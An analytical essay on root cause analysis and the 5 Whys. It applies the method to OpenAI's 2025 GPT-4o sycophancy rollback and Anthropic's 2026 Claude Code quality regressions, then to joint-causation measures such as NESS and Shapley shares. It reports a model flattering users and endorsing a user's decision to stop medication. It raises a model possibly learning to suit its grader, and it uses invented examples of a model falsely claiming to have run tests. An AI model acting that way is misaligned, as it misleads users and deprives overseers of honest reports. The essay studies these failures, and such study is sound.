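The 8% overlap between methods in the ferry study is consistent with the argument in an earlier paper, *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009), that the causes found in an investigation reflect the investigators' model of how accidents happen. The paper examined eight manuals for accident investigators, and every one assumed some such model. The causes found then typically become the list of things to fix. Part of the difference in the ferry study may have a simpler explanation, such as one method dividing events into smaller factors than the other. Still, if an AI company trains all its investigators from one manual, their agreement may come from the manual more than from the evidence.

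Pressure inside an organisation can also produce agreement. In *The problem with root cause analysis*, Peerally, Carr and colleagues (2017) describe hospital investigations in which local staff must examine their own workplace within 60 days in the UK or 45 in the US. These teams may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", perhaps one that leaves out anything the hospital feels unable to change. Two teams from the same hospital could easily choose the same one. Peerally and colleagues also object to the phrase "root cause analysis" because it implies a single cause. They think the 5 Whys makes this worse by encouraging a simple, chronological story.

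In one example, a patient received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. The surgeon had brought the right lens into the operating room, and an assistant had brought the wrong one. The investigators blamed the presence of more than one lens and a failure to double-check. Their plan included training, better documentation, a poster and a protocol that stressed the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it. One repeat doesn't prove that the investigators had the causes wrong, but their plan relied heavily on surgeons choosing the right lens.

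Even if investigators agree on a root cause, they may recommend fixing something else. *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), a follow-up by Lundberg and others, starts from earlier research on the cognitive and political biases that come between finding a cause and fixing it. Hospitals also carry out only some of what investigators recommend, between 45% and 70% of actions according to estimates cited by Peerally and colleagues.

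### What defenders of the technique can reply

A defender could point out that Card wrote the three chains at a desk, which Toyota tells people not to do. Teruyuki Minoura, whose complaint about deduced causes appeared earlier, was Toyota's managing director of global purchasing when he discussed the five questions at a parts fair in Tokyo in 2003. Masuda (2017), in a set of Toyota slides titled *Essence & Evolution of TPS*, illustrates the same complaint with a machine that seized up because nobody had lubricated it. The section manager didn't appreciate maintenance, the general manager had picked the wrong person for the job, the director didn't understand, and so the president was at fault. Each answer seems to follow, but replacing the president would not stop the machine from seizing up again. Masuda advises going to see the problem and to "ask things, not people".

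Ohno's chain also includes a lack of lubrication, and it ends at a missing strainer, but in his example someone had looked at the pump. According to AME, an association for manufacturers, Ohno trained people to observe by drawing a chalk circle on the factory floor and telling them to stand in it and watch for several hours.

Observation would improve Card's chains by removing false answers. If investigators found the printer working, they could rule out two of the three chains. But if the printer were broken and patients with similar names also shared a room, observation would confirm all three. Minoura seems to have seen this difficulty too. Card reports his warning that people who use several sets of five questions have trouble deciding which causes should come first.

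The technique can also branch, as PRISMA does. Card's objection to the single pathway and the 3% figure don't apply to a team that works this way. Card accepts that a more sophisticated team might follow two chains, but replies that healthcare courses have not generally taught the technique like this. Branching also leaves the team with several root causes, and Smits and colleagues found moderate agreement on how many there were when investigators used a method that already branched.

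The best defence of the 5 Whys is that it was never supposed to work alone. Card cites Mark Graban, the consultant who proposed another "why?" for Ohno's example, as saying that it is one part of a much fuller problem-solving process. In such a process, the team can compare possible remedies and try one out, so it doesn't have to assume that the last cause is the best one to fix. The Lincoln Memorial example supports this defence better than Card allows. The Park Service tried the new lighting hours for six weeks and found out about the photographers before deciding whether to keep them.

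This answers Card's objection about distant causes, at least for organisations that follow the whole process. Card replies that hospitals usually borrow the questions without the rest of Toyota's system, and that there is only weak evidence that the full system helps them. The defence also does not solve the problem of determinacy, since two teams can both observe carefully, branch, and still choose different causes to act on.

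A factory can often tolerate that disagreement because its staff soon learn whether a repair worked. If Ohno's team had fitted a strainer and the new shaft had worn out just as fast, they would have known to look again. A hospital that replaces its wristband printer may wait years for another wrong-patient error, so a year without one is only weak evidence that the replacement worked. The language model's developers can test a repair quickly, as the factory can, by giving the model the same coding task a thousand times before the repair and a thousand times after, and comparing the number of false reports.

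## Two AI post-mortems questioned step by step

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a post-mortem detailed enough for a reader to ask "why" step by step, as Ohno did with the pump. OpenAI, which runs the chatbot ChatGPT, explained in 2025 why an update had made its model flatter people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained in 2026 why its programming assistant had got worse. If the 5 Whys can find one root cause for an AI failure, it has a good chance of doing so in these cases, because a single company trained, tested and released each product, and its investigators could question any team.

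### The update that flattered people

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025. On 24 and 25 April OpenAI replaced it with a new version that turned out to be *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please its users at the expense of helping them. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, mention a user who asked as a joke about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from the same days, including one that the model endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous model on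 Monday, which took about a day.

OpenAI explained the failure twice within a week. In the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it gave one main cause, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" from users. Anyone looking for a root cause could have stopped there. The software developer Simon Willison had found this account "relatively thin", but he compared the longer second one, published on 2 May, to a good post-mortem of an outage (Willison, 2025). In the second account, OpenAI discusses what went wrong in training and why its review did not catch the problem, and admits that it released the model even though some testers had doubts. An investigator could start asking "why?" from any of these three problems.

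### The training chain

Why did the model flatter people? Reinforcement learning had made agreeable answers more likely. Why did reinforcement learning have that effect? OpenAI scores answers with several weighted reward signals, and it believes that the changes in this update together weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company had also tried to make better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and of fresher data. Why did it combine these changes in one model? Each had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately, merges them, and evaluates the merged model for launch.

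Adding a new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one isn't changed. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer two points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores one point higher overall (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3). If the two signals have equal weight, the frank answer scores half a point lower, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights of its signals.

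The chain ends here because the next question is how much each change contributed, and OpenAI does not report retraining the model with one of them left out. Writing a week after the release, OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and hedges nearly every link. It says that each change "may have played a part", that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory worsened it in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The last answer in the chain is therefore a hypothesis about how the changes combined, and nobody outside the company can check it.

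Outsiders have suggested further answers. Lambert (2025), who studies how companies train language models, suspects in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model's scores were too easy to raise. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer, as ChatGPT's users do. Both suggestions are plausible, but they rest on general experience of training models, not on OpenAI's data.

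OpenAI's later investigation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traces a chain of causes in training further back. It explains why the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The investigators found that answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", roughly 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. They then compared training outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the versions with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

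The investigators still had to explain why goblins appeared for people who had never chosen the Nerdy personality. They tracked mentions during training and saw them rise by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, so they concluded that the habit had transferred. OpenAI calls its finding the "root cause", and it has better grounds than most for doing so because it supported the main links with comparisons. Even this causal chain contains a loop, because later training can reuse the model's own answers, including those that mention goblins. OpenAI published no such comparison for GPT-4o. If its early assessment was right, a comparison might have found several small contributions and no single signal to remove.

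### The evaluation chain

Why did OpenAI's review miss the flattery? The offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Why did they look good despite the flattery? None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Why did none of them track it? The company was researching related behaviour, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but had not yet made this work part of the release process.

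Why hadn't the research become part of the release process? OpenAI comes closest to an answer when it admits that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the safety risks it already tracked. It adds that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. This describes the company's priorities without explaining them. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone had proposed adding the research to the release process, or who would have had to agree, so the chain ends with a gap in the procedure.

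The know-how to test for sycophancy existed before OpenAI released the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022 and that OpenAI was already working on its own at the time of the release. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, also explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company had a written standard and people who were learning to measure sycophancy, but its release process did not require anyone to test the update against that standard.

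### The release chain

Why did OpenAI release a model that some of its expert testers thought "felt" slightly off? The model had done well in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Why did the A/B test count for more than the testers' objections? OpenAI regarded the objections as subjective, and the offline evaluations also favoured release. Why could an objection about behaviour not stop the launch? The evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had used even its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release.

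Why had OpenAI arranged its release process like that? The answer is again that it reviewed behaviour less formally than other risks, and the document gives no deeper cause. OpenAI writes that "we decided to launch the model" and that this was "the wrong call", but doesn't say who made that decision. Georgetown Law includes the question of who was accountable for authorising the release in its list of open questions.

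The A/B test was also less independent of the training than it looks. OpenAI measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in such tests, among other things, and it had just trained the model on that feedback. A model that has learned to get thumbs-up by flattering people will probably get more of them in the test too. The test could therefore show that users liked the new version, but it was a poor way to find out whether they liked it because it flattered them.

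### Beyond the published account

A *New York Times* article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, traces the causes of the release further back than the company's post does. According to four employees, users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the winning version, which staff called HH. By April 2025, the return rate had become an important measure. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had brought in an audience measurement company in early 2023, when some colleagues still doubted that usage mattered. The focus on usage came from the company's need to justify its valuation and attract investment.

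People who train model behaviour at several AI companies told Lambert, however, that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar". Both reports could be accurate, because return rates could influence the people who choose between finished versions even if the people who train the model don't think about them. In any case, commercial pressure is the kind of remote cause that Reason warned about.

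The employees' accounts also complicate the evaluation chain. In its post, OpenAI gives the impression of a vague unease and explains that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone opened a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy before the release. The two accounts could both be true if nobody had put sycophancy on the formal list of things to test but people noticed it anyway. But they suggest different repairs, because the company needed a better test if nobody recognised the problem, whereas it needed to give a team more power if that team had recognised it and lost the argument.

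On the Monday of the rollback, the teams that work on ChatGPT met to find out what had happened. They examined what had gone into HH and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, a problem the article calls "the culprit". Yet the company's main lesson was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. It had found the cause in the training chain but took its remedy from the evaluation chain, the kind of mismatch that Lundberg's follow-up study examined.

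Other people who knew the case named different causes. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used people's feedback. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. Lambert blames a training setup whose complexity outgrew its evaluations. None of them was conducting a 5 Whys investigation and they did not all have the same evidence, so this is only a loose test of Card's prediction that teams would disagree. Still, their answers include causes from all three chains and one, the system message, that appears in none of them.

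### Whether the chains meet

The best candidate for a single root cause is that OpenAI did not treat the model's behaviour as a release risk. Both the evaluation chain and the release chain lead to this cause. It passes the but-for test fairly easily. If the company had treated behaviour the way it treated the danger of helping someone build a weapon, it would probably have had a test for sycophancy, and the testers' objections could have stopped HH. The company also had the power to act on this cause, and the first lesson OpenAI lists is that personality and other behavioural issues should block a launch.

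The lack of a release gate for behaviour doesn't explain why training made the model sycophantic. Release checks happen after training, so a stricter gate would have kept the model from the public but left it just as sycophantic. The next candidate, trained with the same rewards, would have had the same fault. The missing gate also doesn't explain why this version flattered people more than the previous one, since OpenAI hadn't treated behaviour as grounds for blocking earlier updates either.

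OpenAI's posts describe the earlier version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, a March update called GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If so, two faulty versions passed through the same process, which is stronger evidence that the process was at fault, and a signal introduced in April can't fully explain what went wrong in training. A sycophancy test might also have failed to stop HH if the evaluators had judged it mainly by comparison with GG.

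Someone who still wanted one root cause could reply that taking behaviour seriously would have changed the training as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provides some evidence for this. It describes how the company scored a later model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. If OpenAI had done this before April, it might never have produced HH. But this argument replaces "OpenAI had no behavioural release gate" with "OpenAI did not give behaviour enough weight anywhere", which covers all three chains by being vague about each. The broader cause would not tell the training team which signal to change, or explain why thumbs-up feedback rewarded flattery.

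A second candidate for the root cause is the company's trust in users' immediate approval, which is close to the cause it gave in its first account. Users' approval served as a reward in training and then helped to decide the release, so this candidate connects the training chain to the release chain. It explains little of the evaluation chain, because the company could have included a sycophancy test in its offline evaluations however much it trusted its users. Like the first candidate, it connects two chains but misses the third. An investigator who began with the training would probably prefer this candidate, while one who began with the evaluations would probably prefer the first.

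### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, consists of a Claude model and a harness, the software that supplies the system prompt, runs tools and controls how much of the earlier conversation the model receives. In March and April 2026 many users complained that Claude Code had got worse, and Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions. On 23 April Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes. Willison (2026) notes that all three faults were in the harness, not the models.

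| Change | Introduced | Fixed | Models affected | Result for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Clearing of old reasoning, with a bug | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Poorer code |

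The effort setting controls how long the model thinks. At the high setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. Users could switch back to high, but most never did. After more complaints, the company restored the high default, and it now calls the move to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

The bug was harder to see. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so that on each new turn the model can see why it made its earlier edits. Anthropic caches recently processed text to avoid processing the history again every turn, but discards the cached text after a period of inactivity. Someone who returned after more than an hour would have to wait and pay for the whole history to be processed again. To make the restart cheaper, Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once, when the user returned.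 By mistake, Claude Code went on dropping it at every later turn and kept only the latest block, so the model had less and less record of its own reasons. Each of these requests also missed the cache, which probably used up people's usage limits faster, so one bug led to two complaints that seemed unrelated.

The three changes looked like one broad decline because they affected users in different combinations. Someone who worked without long breaks in late March was affected only by the lower effort setting, while a colleague who resumed a session after lunch could also encounter the bug. The first two changes overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. The third began six days after Anthropic released the bug fix, when many users already believed that the product was getting worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback, and its staff and evaluations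 did not reproduce the problems.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* describes an audit by one user, Stella Laurenzo, who tried to measure the decline from outside. She analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had moved from researching code before changing it towards editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Those findings fit Anthropic's explanation, but they would also fit a single fault in the model, which is what many users suspected.

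Anthropic could separate the causes because it had introduced them on different days as separate pieces of software and could undo them one at a time. OpenAI had merged its changes into one set of weights, so restoring the old version of GPT-4o removed all at once the training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the memory changes and the fresher data. This reduced the flattery but didn't show which change had caused it.

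### What the ablation established

The third change was an instruction added to the system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality in the evaluations it ran.

During the investigation the engineers ran more *ablations*, experiments that remove one component and measure what changes. They removed lines from the system prompt and used a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The engineers tied the drop to the length limit and withdrew that instruction. The comparison helped them single out one line of the prompt, much as comparison with the neighbouring machine singled out the missing strainer in Ohno's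 example.

The 3% drop comes from one evaluation among several, so InfoQ's phrase "3% quality drop" makes the result sound broader than it is. Anthropic does not give the number of evaluations or say how much the scores vary from run to run. Anyone who tests enough prompt lines on enough evaluations will see some scores fall by chance, although chance is a less likely explanation here because both models showed the drop. Anthropic also says that the instruction did its harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same line might do less damage in a different prompt. These doubts hardly mattered for the decision to remove the sentence, because removing it had almost no downside.

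An investigator could still look for a single cause behind the three technical ones. All the changes were meant to save time or computing. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic cleared idle sessions to save money and used users' waiting time as an excuse. The company told Fortune that computing power was a constraint across the industry, and its head of growth said, according to Fortune, that usage patterns had "changed fundamentally" since Anthropic designed its subscription plans. Scarce computing power may well be why Anthropic attempted all three changes. But it does not explain the bug, since the saving would have worked without it, and it is not something an engineer could correct.

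### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic had fixed all three faults by 20 April, and an investigator who only wanted to get Claude Code working again could have stopped there, as Ohno did at the strainer. The post goes on to discuss why the company had not caught them sooner. InfoQ reports that internal evaluations and staff use failed to catch any of the three, which is not quite right about the first. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, but the company misjudged how much its users would mind the loss of intelligence.

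The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing the bug in most command-line sessions. The investigators took more than a week to find and confirm it. Anthropic missed the problem with the length limit because its pre-release evaluations were too narrow.

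Each of these answers raises another question. If the company had a broader set of evaluations, why did it wait for complaints before using it on the prompt? Why were so many staff using a version of Claude Code that differed from the public one? Anthropic also reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With the newer Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code repositories, the reviewer found the bug, while Opus 4.6 did not. One could then ask why the reviewer had lacked those repositories. On such questions, the post describes promised changes but gives little explanation of how the problems arose.

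The company had faced the same question before. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run the models made Claude's answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists them as requests that went to the wrong servers, outputs with odd characters or broken code, and a tendency to select lower-quality responses. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this decline, too, had at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's public notice of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), refers to "root causes" in the plural. The company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long and said it would change its processes.

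In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a Hacker News discussion among programmers after the 2026 post-mortem, one user recalled a remedy from September 2025, "Quality evaluations in more places", and asked why it had not caught the prompt change or the caching bug. A likely reply is that the 2025 faults lay in the servers and the 2026 faults in the harness, so tests designed after the first failure covered the wrong layer. One can then ask why Anthropic had not extended them to the harness. The technical chains had clear ends because engineers could undo a change and see what happened. This chain has no such end because nobody can rerun the autumn of 2025 with a different testing policy.

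### What became of the remedies

Anthropic promised in April 2026 that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, continue the ablations, and gradually introduce any change that might reduce intelligence. It does not appear to have since reported how these measures have worked. InfoQ cited a Reddit user who said that instructions to be brief remained in the system prompt after the company had announced their removal. The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise", which are not the word limits that Anthropic said it had removed, so both statements may be true.

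OpenAI has said more. In May 2025 it promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions. At the end of July, Georgetown Law objected that the company had neither published technical details of its fixes nor arranged independent verification. Eight days later, OpenAI published figures in the GPT-5 system card. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

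These are large improvements, though OpenAI measured them itself and had trained the model on a sycophancy score. OpenAI does not say whether the same grader produced the training score and the test results. If so, the model may have learned partly to suit the grader. OpenAI also gives no threshold for the figures, so readers can't tell what score would stop a launch. In October the company filled another gap that its post-mortem had named. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, which was still only a research topic when OpenAI released HH.

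Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley messaged employees that same month, saying that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November and was soon investigating complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. This was the investigation in which a safety researcher asked colleagues to count mentions of goblins as well.

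## Causes that produce a failure only together

OpenAI's early assessment of GPT-4o's flattery suspected that several training changes had each looked beneficial alone but did harm in combination. A single chain of "why?" questions is a poor fit for such a case because it allows each effect only one cause. Philosophers and legal scholars have long studied joint causes, and some of their definitions are precise enough to use in calculations. Applying these definitions to small invented examples shows when one cause stands out and how many repairs would have prevented the failure.

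### Necessary causes and sufficient sets

A factor passes the *but-for test* if the failure would not have happened without it, with everything else unchanged. Suppose a language model falsely claims to have tested a user's code, but would have run the tests if its time limit had been a minute longer. The short time limit then passes the but-for test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test for factual causes in criminal law and in torts, the law of civil wrongs. It is appealing because it seems to show whether the defendant's act made a difference.

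The test breaks down when a failure has more causes than it needs. Suppose two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it together. With only one of them, the house would still have burned, so neither fire passes the test. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, object that this result conflicts with the laws of nature, common sense and court decisions. Some lawyers try to save the test by describing the injury in more detail, as the destruction of a house by two fires, which could not have happened without both. Wright and Puppe reply that this would make anything a cause if it were added to the description, even the hat an injured person was wearing.

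The philosopher Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, starts from experts who say that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. It was not sufficient either, because the fire also needed inflammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit and these other conditions were enough together, and the others would not have been enough without it. Mackie calls such a factor an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a set that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and Y,

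P happens exactly when (A and X) or Y happens,

and neither A nor X is enough by itself. In the example, A is the short circuit, X is the inflammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, and Y covers every other way the fire could have started.

Mackie thinks that people who say "A caused P" often also imply that no sufficient set without A was present at the time. Neither fire meets this condition, because the other belongs to a sufficient set that excludes it. In 1985, the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test that drops this condition. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* recounts that Wright built on Mackie and on Hart and Honoré, and defined a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, or *NESS*. One fire, the oxygen and the house form a set that is sufficient for the house's destruction, even without the other fire. If the fire in that set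 is removed, the remaining conditions are no longer sufficient. The same reasoning applies to the other fire, so each fire is a cause.

The conditions in the set must have actually produced the failure. Wright and Puppe describe someone who drinks a lethal dose of poison and is beheaded while it is still spreading through the body. The poison would have killed the person within hours, but the beheading caused the death. Similarly, if a time limit stops a model's tests before they reach a bug that would have crashed them, the time limit caused the missing results, not the bug. An investigator would still want to fix the bug, because the tests would crash on it if the time limit were longer.

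An absence can also be a cause. According to Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, an absence usually contributes to a result by causing the failure of a process that would have prevented that result. One example is a release gate that lacks a test for false reports.

### What makes a cause dominant

An investigator who names one root cause needs a reason to choose it over the other factors, and the best reason would be that it alone made the difference. Suppose several factors contributed to a failure and none of them caused another. One of them is the *dominant cause* if removing it alone would have prevented the failure and removing any other single factor would not have. If a factor is the absence of something, removing it means supplying what was missing. A failure can have at most one dominant cause among the listed factors, and many have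 none.

The list has to leave out factors that caused one another. In a simple chain, removing any link would have prevented the failure, so every link passes the but-for test and none could be dominant. Even with this restriction, Ohno's missing strainer is not dominant if the metal scrap is also on the list, because the damage required both.

Suppose a released model gives users false test reports. Its reward signal favoured answers that sounded finished, no release gate checked for false reports, and a manager overruled a tester who had doubts about the model. Each factor passes the but-for test, meaning that the failure would not have happened without it, so none is the main cause. A better reward signal would have prevented the false reports, and either a test for them or a manager who listened to the tester would have blocked the release. Each team can truthfully say that another team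 could have prevented the failure, but each could also have prevented it itself.

Suppose instead that the causes are three changes to the training. The team added a reward based on users' ratings, introduced example answers that always end in success, and dropped examples in which the model admits that it ran out of time. Any two of these changes are enough to produce false reports, but one alone is harmless. None passes the but-for test, because if the team undoes one change, the other two still produce the failure. Again none dominates, but this time prevention takes two repairs. All three changes pass the NESS test, since each forms a sufficient set with either of the others. An engineer who removed them one at a time, restoring each before trying the next, would see false reports every time and might wrongly conclude that none of them was a cause. Courts in English-speaking countries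 avoid that mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they impose liability for harmful acts even when any two of three were enough to cause the harm and no single one was necessary.

When no single cause passes the but-for test, asking "why?" again sometimes finds an earlier cause that does. Mackie imagines a cricket team whose wicket-keeper, also a good batsman, is injured during a match. He can't bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either setback alone would have lost the match, so neither passes the test, but the injury that led to both does. Similarly, if one instruction to improve users' ratings led to all three training changes, the instruction passes even though no single change does. If the changes had three unrelated origins, asking further makes the list of causes longer without finding a single one to fix.

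The number of repairs also depends on how the safeguards work together. Suppose that no tester raised any doubts, that the release gate had no test for false reports, and that the manager would have released the model whatever the tests showed. Adding the test alone would have changed nothing, because the manager would have ignored the result, and a more careful manager alone would have had no result to act on. In this case only the training fault passes the but-for test, so it is the dominant cause. The evaluators and the manager can each say, correctly, that doing their own job better would not have prevented the failure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when several people each neglect a duty and any one omission would have been enough for the harm, courts mostly hold none of them liable, but a company that wants working safeguards has less reason to accept this excuse.

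### Degrees of responsibility and Shapley shares

A cause can also matter to a greater or lesser degree. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a factor's degree of responsibility for a result as

1 ÷ (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the result depended on this factor. A factor that is not a cause at all has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote decided the outcome, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive and has degree 1. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, gives the example of a forest fire that follows a lightning strike and a dropped match. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, each has degree 1. If either would have been enough, each has degree 1/2.

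The training fault, missing test and overruled warning were all needed for the failure, so each has degree 1, which shows that the degrees don't have to add up to 1. Any two of the three training changes were enough for the failure, so each has degree 1/2, because someone would have to undo one of them before the failure depended on either of the others. In these examples, 1 divided by a factor's degree is the number of repairs in the smallest plan that relies on fixing that factor.

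Chockler and Halpern point out that their measure gives degree 1 both to a single voter who decides an election 1–0 and to each of the hundred voters who win one 100–99, although responsibility seems more spread out among the hundred. To tell such cases apart, they suggest the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that divides a total among the factors that produced it. Each factor's share is the amount it adds when the factors are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

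Three factors can arrive in six orders. If the failure needs all three, the last to arrive completes it. If any two are enough, the second to arrive completes it. Each factor comes last in two of the six orders and second in two, so its share is 1/3 in either case.

| What the failure needs | Factors that pass the but-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Repairs that would prevent it |
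|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training fault, missing test and overruled warning | All three | 1 each | 1/3 each | Any one |
| Any two of three training changes | None | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | Any two |
| Training fault, plus either a missing test or a manager who ignores results | Training fault | 1 for the training fault, 1/2 for each of the others | 2/3 for the training fault, 1/6 for each of the others | The training fault, or both of the others |

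Equal Shapley shares can hide a difference that matters to anyone planning repairs. A company that knew only that three factors each had a one-third share might fix one and expect a third fewer failures, but the fix would either eliminate the failures or not reduce them.

The shares also depend on how people count the factors. If the training fault in the table's first row were counted as two separate changes, both necessary, there would be four factors with a quarter each. Training's total share would rise from a third to a half, although the events were the same. The degree of responsibility has a similar weakness. In another of Halpern's elections, one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, and both support the winner. If each voter must cast all their votes as a block, the smaller voter is not a cause of the victory. If the voters may split their votes, the smaller voter's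 degree is 1/2. Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and offers several variants, some of which give factors different weights. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Neither measure accounts for what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

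Separating blame from responsibility helps with the evaluators who left out a test because nobody told them the training had changed. Suppose they thought there was a one in ten chance of a fault that only their test would catch. Their degree of blame is then 0.1, although their degree of responsibility is 1. If reading the training notes would have raised their estimate to eight in ten, a critic could argue that they should have read them and that their degree of blame is 0.8. The formula works with either figure, so the choice between them depends on whether reading the notes was part of the evaluators' job.

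### When two changes interact

AI failures are often a matter of degree, because a model gives bad answers at some rate. Suppose a team makes two training changes, A and B, and measures the percentage of bad answers in all four combinations. These numbers are invented:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 5% | 8% |
| With A | 7% | 30% |

Alone, A adds 2 percentage points and B adds 3. If their effects added up, the version with both would give 10% bad answers. If each multiplied the rate by the same factor as it does alone, that version would give about 11%. The actual rate is 30%. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on whether the other is present.

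Removing A from the version with both changes lowers the rate from 30% to 8%, a drop of 22 points. Removing B lowers it to 7%, a drop of 23. These drops add up to 45 points, although the total rise was only 25, because either removal eliminates the 20 points that appear only when A and B are together. The Shapley shares add up to 25 because they split those 20 points equally between A and B. A adds 2 points if it is added first and 22 if it is added second, for an average of 12. B adds 3 or 23, for an average of 13.

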